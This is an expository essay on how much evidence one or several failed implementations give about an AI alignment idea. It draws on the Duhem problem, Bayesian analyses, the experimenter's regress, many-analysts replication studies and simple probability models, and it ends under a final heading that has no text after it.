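# Several independent implementations as evidence about an alignment idea

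## What does one failed attempt at an alignment idea show?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of it consists of general proposals that training or inspecting a model in a certain way will make it easier to control or understand. A research group can only test such a proposal by choosing a particular model, dataset and metric and writing the code. If the hoped-for result does not appear, the proposal may be wrong or the group may have tested it badly, and outsiders often can't tell which. Other groups that implement the proposal independently can sometimes find out, but how much their results add depends on which explanations the first failure left open.

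### Ideas, implementations and attempts

An *idea* is the general claim being tested. An *implementation* is one version of the idea, with specific code, models, data, settings and measure of success. An *attempt* is one group's test of an idea using one implementation.

The claim that bread dough needs no kneading if it rests for long enough is an idea. A recipe with a particular flour, a quarter of a teaspoon of yeast and eighteen hours of rest is an implementation of that idea, and one baker's loaf from the recipe is an attempt. If the loaf comes out flat, the idea may still be right. The yeast may have been dead, or the recipe may be bad and a different one without kneading might have worked.

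Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The idea is that the strong model can learn more from those labels than they contain. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The idea is that those directions match concepts people can recognise and use. Someone who says that sparse autoencoders "don't work" may mean that one attempt failed, that one design isn't worth pursuing, or that the idea is wrong, and these claims need very different amounts of evidence.

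### Where the blame can fall

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem pointed out that a physicist trying to refute a hypothesis must derive the prediction from that hypothesis together with many other assumptions, including assumptions about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that there is "at least one error" among the hypothesis and these assumptions, but not where it is.

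The other assumptions go by the name of auxiliary hypotheses. In an alignment attempt they include these:

- the code does what its authors think it does;
- the tuning gave the method a fair chance;
- the model is large enough for the effect to appear;
- the data suit the method;
- the measure would register success if success occurred.

If the idea (I) and all of these together (A) jointly imply a result that does not occur, then I and A cannot both be true. Logic alone does not show that I is false, so anyone who wants to keep I can do so by giving up some part of A.

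One of Duhem's own examples involves the last item in the list. Otto Wiener set out to refute F. E. Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Together with the accepted optics of the day, the claim implied that certain interference bands should appear. They did not, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But in the accepted optics the measure of brightness was the average kinetic energy of the vibration, and Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim is consistent with the result if one uses the average potential energy instead. An alignment idea that fails a test can be defended in the same way, and sometimes the defence is right. For example, a method that makes a model's errors easier to spot without making them rarer will show no improvement on any measure that only counts errors.

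Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit did not match the predictions of Newton's mechanics. Astronomers kept the mechanics, blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. They then tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by positing another planet, Vulcan. Both moves looked sensible beforehand, but Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's anomaly had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

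Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the fault from the behaviour of the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. Machine-learning researchers are somewhere in between. They can swap the dataset and leave the rest of the code alone, but the parts interact, so a part that works in one combination may still cause the failure in another. For example, a learning rate that suits a small model may ruin the training of a large one.

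Even if logic alone doesn't show whether the main idea or an auxiliary assumption caused a failure, few researchers think every candidate equally likely. Bayesian writers, who represent belief as a probability that evidence raises or lowers, have tried to make this precise. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, returned to a case he had first analysed in 1979. Nineteenth-century astronomers used Newtonian theory to derive a rate for the moon's gradual speeding-up, assuming that disturbances such as tidal friction were too small to matter, and the rate was wrong. Dorling supposes an astronomer who beforehand gives the theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. After the failure, the probability of the assumption drops to 0.003, while that of the theory drops only to about 0.897.

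The theory's higher starting probability does much less to protect it than Dorling had supposed. When the starting values are reversed, so that the theory begins at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 and the assumption still falls to 0.067. The theory holds up because its rivals could not explain the moon either. Dorling guesses that only about two per cent of the belief an astronomer of the time gave to rival theories went to ones that would have led anyone to expect such an effect.

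Alignment ideas mostly lack this protection. The rival to "this method helps" is usually "this method does not help", which predicts that the attempt will fail. Dorling makes a similar point about the social sciences, where it is generally easy to find a plausible rival theory that predicts the embarrassing result. If we keep his original starting values but make the failure as likely under the rival as under a false auxiliary, his formula lowers the probability of the theory from 0.9 to about 0.78 and that of the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.13. A single failure therefore does count against the idea, though it counts more against the less certain assumption. In a 2001 paper on the Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses, Michael Strevens showed that when a failure bears on the idea only by ruling out the combination of idea and auxiliaries, the idea loses more the more confidence the auxiliaries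 deserved beforehand. A failure by a careful group using code that has worked on similar problems should therefore lower people's confidence in the idea more than a failure in a weekend project.

In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Deborah Mayo (1996) argues that none of this solves Duhem's problem. If we give the auxiliary the numbers that Dorling assigns to the theory, the blame falls on the theory instead, so the numbers themselves need justifying. She expects that scientists who defended a verdict by citing their own degrees of belief would be told to find evidence. Her own rule is that a failure does not count against a theory until the auxiliary has passed a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false. She also distinguishes having grounds to blame an auxiliary from lacking grounds to clear it, and on her reading the moon's anomaly alone showed at most that scientists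 lacked grounds to clear it.

Proponents of a failed method often answer that the tuning was bad. Usually this shows only that nobody has ruled out bad tuning, which is a fair reason to withhold a verdict on the idea but doesn't suggest that better tuning would have made it work. Rough probabilities like Dorling's are good enough for a group deciding what to try next, since they indicate which possible cause to check first. For a published verdict, Mayo's demand seems better, because readers who start from different probabilities will otherwise reach different verdicts.

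### Negative or merely inconclusive

All of this assumes that the attempt really failed, but many attempts that report "no significant improvement" were too imprecise to detect one. A *negative result* comes from an attempt precise enough to show that the hoped-for effect is absent or too small to matter. Without that precision, the result is *inconclusive*. To tell the two apart, researchers can choose the smallest effect worth having, preferably before seeing the data, and check whether the confidence interval (the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data) lies entirely below it.

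In an invented example, researchers test weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model (the student) learns from a weaker teacher's labels. The teacher answers 70% of test questions correctly, and the strong model answers 90% when trained on true labels. The researchers score the student by the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's gain over the teacher divided by the gain that true labels would have given. They have decided that a PGR below 0.2 would be of no use. The student scores 70%, the same as its teacher, so the estimated PGR is 0. If the student's score is uncertain by one percentage point either way and the other two scores are exact, the interval for the PGR runs from −0.05 to 0.05. The whole interval is below 0.2, so the result is negative.

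If the strong model reaches only 74% on true labels and everything else stays the same, the gap shrinks to four points. One point of uncertainty is then a quarter of the gap, so the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.25 and a PGR of 0.2 is still possible. Both groups would estimate a PGR of 0 and report no significant gain, but only the group with the wide gap has learnt that its implementation fails. An interval from 0.03 to 0.12 would be significantly above zero but would still count as a negative result by the group's own standard.

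A confidence interval covers only the kinds of variation that the group sampled. If the group does five runs with different random seeds but the same learning rate, the interval covers only variation between seeds, and the learning rate could be wrong in all five. A narrow interval can therefore establish that an implementation fails without answering Duhem's question of why it fails.

### The experimenter's regress

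If a failed attempt counts only when the experimenters were competent, someone has to judge their competence, and the easiest way to do that is to check whether they got the right result. The sociologist Harry Collins called this circularity the experimenter's regress. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, summarises the view he opposes as saying that a correct outcome is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome.

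Collins's main case is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that general relativity predicts. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed that large metal bars in his laboratories were detecting them. Six other experiments found nothing. To know whether those six detectors were good, physicists had to know whether there were waves of that strength to detect, and to know that, they needed a good detector. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins 1981) describes the critics' results as essentially ambivalent, since a physicist who saw nothing could attribute this to the absence of waves or to a lack of skill. In Collins's account, the dispute ended around 1975 for everyone but Weber and his supporters, when critics began to publish flatly negative readings of these results. Richard Garwin published the first, which seems to have emboldened the others.

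Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, holds that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result before anyone decided to be blunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which argues his side, lists them. The critics had exchanged data and analysis programs with one another and confirmed their results. Weber preferred a different, nonlinear method of analysis, so they also tried that on their own data and still saw no sign of an effect. They fed acoustic pulses of known energy into their bars and recovered the signal, but Weber's procedure did not detect such pulses, whether he or his critics applied it. Weber had also admitted a programming error that produced spurious coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings that turned out to be four hours apart.

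The pulses are a *positive control*, which is a case where the method is known to work, run to show that the attempt could have detected success. It breaks the circle because it tests competence without relying on the disputed answer. A working detector should have shown a pulse of known energy passing through the bar, whether or not gravitational waves were passing through the laboratory. The baker can do the same by making an ordinary kneaded loaf with the same yeast in the same oven. If that loaf is flat too, the failure of the unkneaded one is not evidence about kneading.

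Collins did not accept that calibration had to settle the matter. Summarizing the relevant chapter of *Changing Order* (1985), he notes that one can always ask whether the artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave closely enough, and that Weber could have held out for longer by rejecting the comparison. He also protests that Franklin misreads him, since he claims neither that the critics behaved irrationally nor that replication is impossible. Their disagreement is therefore fairly narrow. Collins is right that every positive control assumes that the control resembles the real case. But if Weber had rejected the pulses, he would have had to explain how a wave disturbs a bar differently from a pulse of the same energy. Physicists can investigate that question without first agreeing on whether the waves are there, so the control replaces a circular dispute with a smaller, ordinary one.

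Gravitational waves do exist. The LIGO detectors first recorded one in 2015, but it was far too faint for Weber's bars to detect. The six experiments found no waves as strong as those Weber had reported, but they could not rule out weaker ones.

When a group reports that an alignment method failed, the method's proponents often reply that the group must have tuned it badly, but their only evidence of bad tuning is the failure itself. A control can stop this regress by testing the group's implementation separately. For weak-to-strong training, a group could take true labels, flip a random tenth of them, and train the strong model on the result. Neural networks often average out random errors like these, so if the strong model is no more accurate than the labels, the training code or its settings are probably at fault. For sparse autoencoders, a group could build artificial activations from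 directions it chose and check that the autoencoder finds them.

Collins's objection applies to both. A real weak model makes systematic errors, which a strong student may learn to copy, and real activations are messier than any a researcher would construct. Passing the easy control therefore shows little more than that the code works. A better control is to reproduce a published success of the same method with the same code before moving to the new task. If the idea has never worked anywhere, the group has no such control and can only check the parts.

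Controls can also mislead when researchers adjust their equipment to pass them. Giacomo Morpurgo searched for free quarks, which would carry a third or two thirds of the electron's charge. At first his apparatus gave a continuous spread of charges. He moved the capacitor plates further apart, obtained only whole-number charges, and reported finding no fractional ones. Andrew Pickering, another sociologist of science, reads this as an experimenter adjusting his equipment until it agreed with a theory he was prepared to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that experiments since Robert Millikan's had established the unit of charge, and that an apparatus unable to reproduce it could not be trusted. That answer seems right, but an adjustment that produces whole-number charges could in principle also hide fractional ones, so a control is safe only if a sound implementation would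 pass it whether the idea is true or false.

### Four kinds of repetition

After one failure, "someone should replicate this" can mean at least four different things, and each deals with a different suspect.

| Repetition | What stays the same | Rival explanation it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same code | Code, data, settings and measure | A lucky or unlucky run, a faulty machine, a mistake in reporting |
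| Reanalysing the same data | The recorded outputs | An error or an odd choice in the analysis |
| Rewriting the same method | The method as its authors describe it | Bugs and undocumented settings in the original code |
| Designing a new test of the same idea | Only the idea | A poor choice of model, task, data or measure |

Rerunning an experiment takes little effort but rules out the fewest explanations for a failure. Using the same random seed mainly checks for machine faults and reporting errors, while using new seeds also checks for chance. Neither removes a bug in the code. More runs would only have repeated Weber's programming error, for example, but a separate analysis of the same recordings could expose it. Reanalysis cannot correct problems that arose before the data existed, such as a student model that stopped training too early.

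The natural way to check for a suspected bug is to rewrite the code from the published description. If the new code succeeds, the old code or some unstated setting in it was at fault, and the idea is worth considering again. If the new code also fails, a bug becomes a less likely explanation, but the second failure is weaker evidence if the second group reused parts of the first group's software. A rewrite cannot reveal flaws in the design, because two groups that follow the same description will both use the same model that was too small, or the same measure that could not detect success.

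A failure can begin to count against the idea, rather than just one implementation, only if a new design also fails. But a new design is the hardest kind of repetition to interpret, because it brings its own auxiliary assumptions. If it succeeds, it is unclear at first which of the changes made the difference. It may also fail for a new reason, so each new design needs its own positive control.

Agreement across different designs is strong evidence when the results are positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which biologists see the same pattern of dense bodies in cells through microscopes that work on different physical principles. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if all of those instruments produced the same false pattern. Failures don't provide a distinctive pattern to compare in this way. A broken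 detector gives a flat record, and so does a working detector when there is nothing to detect, so a second flat record adds little until its owners have shown that their detector was working.

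## How far do competent teams differ when they test the same claim?

Suppose five groups test an alignment idea and two report that it fails. To interpret this split, it helps to know how often competent groups disagree about a claim in ordinary research. Social scientists, neuroscientists and economists have measured this with many-analysts studies, in which many teams separately test the same claim, usually on the same data. Sharing the data removes one large source of disagreement, so any remaining spread comes from the teams' choices and mistakes.

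### Same data, different answers

In *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same dataset on football players and asked whether referees are more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. (An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for dark-skinned players.) Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine found no significant relationship. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other variables that an analysis holds constant. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs and peer ratings of their analyses explained little of the spread in results.

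The split of twenty to nine overstates how much the teams disagreed. None of the nine found a significant effect in the other direction, and a team that misses significance may have almost the same estimate as one that reaches it. Suppose two teams estimate an effect at 0.20 and 0.18, each with a standard error of 0.095. The first estimate is 2.1 standard errors from zero, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96, and the second is 1.9, which doesn't. Teams can also reach the same conclusion with very different estimates. With the same standard error, estimates of 0.2 and 0.9 would both be reported as significant effects. The spread in effect sizes therefore has to be measured separately from the spread in conclusions. Someone who wants to know whether an alignment method does anything will care mostly about the conclusions, but someone deciding whether it beats a simpler method by enough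 to be worth using needs the effect sizes.

For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had made risky choices. The teams tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams processed the data in the same way. The share of teams reporting activity was 84% for one hypothesis, only about 6% for three, and between 21% and 37% for the other five. Yet many teams that disagreed had produced similar statistical maps of the brain before they applied a threshold and decided which points belonged to the region. When the organisers pooled the teams' maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. However, *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses the maps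 of 55 of the teams, points out that this kind of analysis assumes every team's pipeline is correct.

Teams that test the same claim sometimes get estimates that point in different directions. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Seventy-one teams produced numerical results, from 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, for a total of 89. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported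 it in 23 and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

Breznau and colleagues tracked each team's work to try to explain the spread. They identified 166 decisions and used the 107 that at least three teams had made as explanatory variables, along with the researchers' expertise and beliefs. Together these left unexplained about 95% of the total variance in the estimates and 82% of the variance between teams. Some teams had made coding mistakes or run models other than the ones they intended, and their results changed after the organisers failed to reproduce them. Without that check, more of the published spread would have come from such errors. The teams could also revise their models after seeing everyone else's results, but none did.

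Teams' estimates shifted more in a study of finance. In *Nonstandard errors*, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses about trading in European stock-index futures. The spread between teams' estimates was about as large as a typical team's standard error, which measures uncertainty from sampling alone. The participants had expected a smaller spread. The spread narrowed as the teams received comments from anonymous evaluators and later read the papers that the evaluators had rated highest.

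The narrower spread of results is good news if the comments removed mistakes. But a team that rewrites its analysis after reading the top-rated papers is no longer an independent check on them, and the narrowing alone doesn't show whether the results moved closer to the right answer or only closer to each other. For someone collecting attempts at an alignment idea, the useful record is what each group found before it saw the others' work, with revisions kept separately.

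### A hundred claims reanalysed

Each of these studies used a single dataset, and the organisers may have picked questions on which they expected disagreement. To address both problems, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They chose one claim from each study and gave the original data to at least five analysts, who worked alone. The 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses.

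Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they analysed the data however they thought best and reported a single conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In the second, they produced one statistic that the organisers could compare with a particular result in the original paper, and the organisers sometimes specified details such as which cases to exclude. The figures for agreement on conclusions come from the first task and those for effect sizes from the second, so the two sets of figures do not describe quite the same analyses.

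Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Effect sizes agreed less well. The organisers converted them to Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages in units of standard deviation. Of the 396 comparable effect sizes, 34% were within 0.05 of the original. That is a strict standard, since researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, and many of the reanalyses that missed it differed from the original by too little to matter. But 43% differed by more than 0.20. Effects tended to be smaller in the reanalyses than in the original papers, with a median of 0.35 against 0.43. Aczel and colleagues cannot say whether the original authors leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both.

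All the reanalysts reached the original conclusion for 34% of the 100 claims, and more than half of them did for 80%. If each reanalysis had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would have agreed for only about 22% of the claims (0.74⁵). The higher observed figure suggests that disagreement is concentrated in certain claims, and that for others almost any reasonable analysis would reach the same conclusion.

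About one competent reanalysis in four (24%) did not confirm a published claim, even though the analysts had the original data. A lone report of "no effect" is therefore fairly ordinary. The 24% includes both negative and inconclusive results, so it doesn't show how many of these analysts had good evidence against the claim.

Poor statistical work does not seem to explain why some analysts disagreed with the original conclusion. Aczel and colleagues had other researchers judge whether the analyses were acceptable, and compared the ratings with the conclusions for a subset of analyses on which the evaluators agreed. Of the 74 analyses rated high quality, 73% reached the original conclusion, compared with 84% of the 25 rated medium quality. The second group is so small that the gap may well be noise, but if poor work were causing the disagreement, one would expect the high-quality analyses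 to reach the original conclusion more often. The evaluators worked from descriptions of the methods and results and did not check whether the code matched them, so some of the spread may still come from bugs.

Self-rated expertise made no visible difference either. However, most of the analysts rated themselves near the top of the scale, so a study like this could easily miss a difference between experts and beginners. Experience did matter in research using fNIRS, a technique that measures brain activity with near-infrared light, according to *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*. The safest reading is that above some basic level of competence, extra expertise doesn't reliably bring analysts closer together.

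The type of study mattered more. In an experiment, researchers assign people to conditions, whereas in an observational study they record what happens anyway and have to adjust for other differences between the people. Agreement was higher for experiments on each of the measures that Aczel and colleagues used:

| Measure of agreement | All studies | Experimental | Observational |
|---|---|---|---|
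| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.05 of the original | 34% | 44% | 28% |
| Reanalyses that reached the original conclusion | 74% | 82% | 69% |
| Claims for which every reanalyst reached the original conclusion | 34% | 47% | 27% |

Aczel and colleagues suggest that experiments leave analysts fewer choices because they have fewer variables and more control over how the data arise. Even so, for more than half of the experimental claims, at least one analyst did not reach the original conclusion.

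Several features of the study could have biased these figures. The analysts had read the original paper, which may have drawn some of them towards its methods and made the spread look smaller, while others may have wanted to find something new. The organisers also left out papers whose data they could not obtain or whose results failed to reproduce with the original method, and those papers were probably less robust than average. In the Max Planck Society's *Large-scale study finds conclusions often diverge* (2026), Aczel says that the problem is people's unwarranted confidence in a single analysis, and that the findings do not call earlier research into question.

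### When each team designs its own experiment

In all of these studies, the data already existed. Alignment researchers mostly generate their own data by training and testing models, so their disagreements can arise at more stages.

*How strong is the rhythm of perception?* reports a replication in hearing research in which several teams followed the same protocol with their own participants. The teams with the strongest and weakest effects differed significantly, and the authors note that these two might have reached opposite conclusions if each had worked alone. They also warn that a significance test means little when the two extremes were picked for comparison beforehand. Judging by the reported statistics, those two teams had only thirteen participants between them, so chance could account for much of the difference.

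Landy and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, went further and let the teams design the experiments. Fifteen teams independently wrote materials to test the same five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and implicit cognition. One hypothesis was that people trust a negotiator less if the negotiator opens with an extreme offer. To test it, a team had to invent a situation, decide what to compare it with and choose how to measure trust. The organisers then recruited more than 15,000 participants in two large samples and randomly assigned them to the versions, so any systematic difference in the results had to come from the materials.

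For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. Even the hypothesis with the narrowest range had estimates from *d* = −0.37 to 0.26. When Aczel's analysts worked on existing data, only 2% of reanalyses produced a reversal. That 2% isn't strictly comparable with the four in five, because one unusual design among many can produce a reversal for a whole hypothesis. But it seems clear that teams can disagree much more when they design the test than when they only analyse the results.

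This is the closest parallel to several groups each building their own version of an alignment method. In both cases, the groups share only a general claim, and each must decide what counts as a test of it. For example, a group testing whether debate between two AI systems helps a human judge has to choose the questions, debaters, judges, rules and comparison. Any of those choices could reverse the result, and the group couldn't tell from its own data, just as none of Landy's teams could have discovered from its own participants that its materials gave a different result from the other teams' materials.

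Landy and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the hypothesis from that of the team. Practically none of the variation in effect sizes came from a team's general skill at designing materials, while a considerable part came from which hypothesis was being tested. When the organisers combined all the versions, they found overall support for two hypotheses and a lack of support for the other three. Results varied widely between individual designs, but with enough designs, differences between better and worse ideas were still detectable. If the results had depended almost entirely on the choice of design, a second and third implementation would tell us little about the idea.

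Other scientists could also partly predict the results, including which versions of the same hypothesis would give larger effects, so outsiders can see at least some of the influence of design. A group about to test an alignment idea could show its plan to a few researchers and ask what they expect. If they all predict failure for reasons unrelated to the idea, the group should probably change the plan.

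### Vague questions and data cleaning

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the red-card data and concluded that the teams had disagreed mainly because the research question was unclear. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players?" could mean either whether such players receive more red cards or whether referees punish the same foul more harshly when the player is dark-skinned. An analyst answering the second question should adjust for the player's position, since defenders foul more often than others, but that adjustment would be a mistake for the first question. Two teams that read the question differently can therefore both be right. When Auspurg and Brüderl fixed a precise question and used it to decide which covariates to include, the results varied only within a narrow range.

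*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) makes a similar complaint about the immigration study. Engzell points out that the teams had at least two measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, so they were testing several hypotheses, and it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied. He adds that most of the estimates were close to zero. An earlier study of the same question had also mostly failed to support the hypothesis, so one could describe the exercise as a successful replication of a null result. Much of the variation was between different models run by the same team, which ordinary papers already report.

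Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that broad variation remained after they adjusted for which measures each team used. They estimate that 11.2% of the total variance was between teams, which largely confirms Engzell's point that most of the spread is within teams. But they argue that even a share of that size led to serious disagreement in the conclusions, and that a published paper usually has only one headline conclusion. They say nobody had the evidence to know whether more precise hypotheses would have brought the teams' results closer together.

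For *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2025) asked 146 teams to estimate how a US programme for undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children affected full-time employment. Every team did the task three times, first with few constraints, then following a set research design, and finally following that design with data the organisers had already cleaned. The interquartile range of the estimates (the width of the middle half) was 3.1 percentage points in the first round. It rose to 4.0 in the second, largely because teams did not follow the design exactly, and fell to 2.4 in the third.

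Data cleaning includes deciding who is eligible, what to do with missing answers and which years to keep, and few researchers regard these steps as part of their method. In the first round, the interquartile range of the sample sizes was about 295,000 people, so the teams were hardly studying the same population. An earlier paper by Huntington-Klein and colleagues had already found that many of the decisions behind such differences would probably never appear in a publication. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) quotes that remark and reports that AI models given one analysis task many times also diverged mostly in data preparation.

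Auspurg and Brüderl are probably right about the red cards, but their explanation doesn't account for all the disagreement between teams. The economists' second round specified the design, and the spread did not shrink. When the data were clean as well, about three quarters of the original spread remained. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* describes a challenge in which analysts reached different results even on simulated brain scans, where they had fewer choices than in a real study. Aczel and colleagues think that vague claims contributed to the disagreement in their sample, but they could not test this. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, attribute part of the spread in earlier studies to three pitfalls that analysts could learn to avoid.

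The objection about vague questions seems more serious for alignment than for football. The claim "Sparse autoencoders find directions that people can use" leaves out what people want to use the directions for and what they would use otherwise. A group trying to detect harmful prompts and a group trying to explain a model's arithmetic may both say they are testing this claim. If one succeeds and the other fails, their results may not conflict. Before counting successes and failures, someone has to state the claim precisely enough that every attempt counted tests the same thing, which will rule out some attempts as irrelevant.

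### What carries over to machine learning

The lesson about small undocumented choices probably carries over best. Machine-learning researchers also filter their data, word their prompts, decide when to stop training and choose which saved version of a model to evaluate, and papers often mention these steps briefly or not at all. A second group that follows the published description will fill the gaps differently. If it gets a different result, comparing the two groups' data files may be a better first step than arguing about the theory.

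The weak relation between expertise and agreement is also a reason to be wary of judging an attempt by who made it. A good group is less likely to make crude errors, but skilled analysts in these studies regularly reached different answers, and skill at designing materials explained almost none of the variation in results in Landy's study. An attempt by a reputable team still needs a positive control.

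These percentages do not carry over to alignment research. Aczel's figure of 74% is how often analysts confirm a published positive claim when they have the original paper and its data. Alignment groups usually change the data, the models and the measure of success as well as the analysis, so their results should vary more, perhaps at least as much as in Landy's study. Every team in that study had participants from the same pool, whereas two groups testing weak-to-strong training may use different strong models, which is more like running one version of a psychology experiment on adults and the other on children.

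Results are also hard to compare when teams use different measures. Aczel and colleagues could not convert every result into Cohen's *d*, even though all of their analysts were using standard statistics. One alignment group may report the performance gap recovered, another the accuracy of human judges, and a third how often people find an explanation helpful. These measures have no common unit, so readers can compare only the groups' conclusions, and each group will have judged success by its own standard. To make their effect sizes comparable, groups would have to agree on at least one shared measure before they start.

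Machine learning is better placed in other respects. Most of its studies are experiments, the type of study that held up better under reanalysis. Researchers can also exchange parts of their experiments, which psychologists can rarely do. Suppose one group finds that a strong model clearly outperforms its weak teacher, and another group finds no gain. Each group can run its own training code on the other's models and data. If the gain appears whenever they use the first group's models and data, whichever code they run, the code is not the cause, and they can next test the models and data separately. If the gain appears only with the first group's code, the second group should look for a bug or a bad setting. These two extra runs would show whether the disagreement comes from the code, whereas Breznau and colleagues could not find the source of disagreement among their teams even after recording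 more than a hundred decisions.

The exchange works only if both groups have published, or at least kept, what they did. The organisers of a many-analysts study know about every team that took part, and Breznau and colleagues promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found. Nobody keeps a list of everyone who tries to implement an alignment idea. A group whose attempt fails may drop it without telling anyone, or adjust the settings until it works and publish only the last version, so the published results could vary much less than the results of all attempts.

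## How much more do several failures show than one?

Several failures of the same idea should count against it more than a single failure does, and Bayes' rule lets us calculate how much more. The calculation needs numbers that nobody knows well for alignment ideas, such as how often a competent group would succeed with an idea that works. The values used here are only illustrative, but they help show how much each unknown affects the conclusion.

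### Independent failures

An idea counts as sound here if competent groups can get a useful effect from it with at least some reasonable implementations. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds if the idea is sound, and suppose for now that an unsound idea never appears to succeed. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p* if the idea is sound and with probability 1 if it isn't. So 1 − *p* is the chance of the kind of failure the Duhem problem describes, where something other than the idea goes wrong.

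Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the idea is sound divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after a result = odds before × (chance of the result if sound ÷ chance of the result if unsound)

Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the idea is sound by 1 − *p*, and *n* independent failures multiply them by (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Someone who starts at even odds ends with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

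If *p* is 0.5, one failure lowers belief from 0.5 to 0.33, and five lower it to 0.03. If *p* is 0.1, five failures lower it to 0.37, and reaching 0.03 takes 33. So five failures of an idea that is hard to implement are weaker evidence than one failure of an idea that works half the time. For the same reason, inconclusive attempts are weak evidence.

The starting belief matters too, but its effect is simpler. With *p* at 0.5, five failures divide anyone's odds by 32. A proponent who starts at 0.8 ends at 0.11, and a sceptic who starts at 0.2 ends at 0.008. If they agree on *p*, they can agree on the factor of 32 despite their different starting beliefs. This partly answers Mayo's worry about verdicts that rest on personal probabilities.

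Proponents of a failed idea often say that it is hard to get right, which means that *p* is low. That may be true, but an idea that works in one competent attempt out of ten is less useful, and its proponents should have expected from the start that most attempts would fail.

Dividing ideas into sound and unsound is a simplification. Ioannidis (2005) uses the same framework in a paper on false research findings, and *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that this framework treats hypotheses as either true or false. A real alignment method might help a little, or help only with some models. For such a method, "sound" has to mean that its effect is at least as large as the smallest one worth having.

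### When failures come together

Multiplying by 1 − *p* each time assumes that one failure is no evidence about whether the next attempt will fail. This would be wrong even if the groups shared no code, data or assumptions, because nobody knows *p*. Suppose a sound idea is equally likely to be easy (*p* = 0.9) or hard (*p* = 0.1). The average is 0.5, so one failure still lowers belief to 0.33. But the chance that five attempts at a sound idea all fail is about 0.295, nearly all of it from the hard case, and belief ends at 0.23 instead of 0.03. The early failures suggest that the idea, if sound, is hard, so further failures are weaker evidence against it.

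The beta-binomial model extends this from two values of *p* to the whole range. Each sound idea has its own *p*, drawn from a beta distribution, whose shape between 0 and 1 is set by two parameters, α and β. Every attempt at the idea succeeds with that probability. The average *p* is α/(α + β), and the correlation between any two attempts at the same idea is 1/(α + β + 1), as *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* sets out. For an average of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.3, α and β must both be about 1.17.

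The chance that an attempt fails, given that the *k* attempts before it all failed, is (β + *k*)/(α + β + *k*). For the five attempts this gives 0.50, 0.65, 0.73, 0.78 and 0.82. Their product is 0.151, almost five times the 0.031 for independent attempts. The fifth failure lowers belief in the idea only from 0.16 to 0.13, because by then failure is very likely whether or not the idea is sound.

### A flaw that every attempt shares

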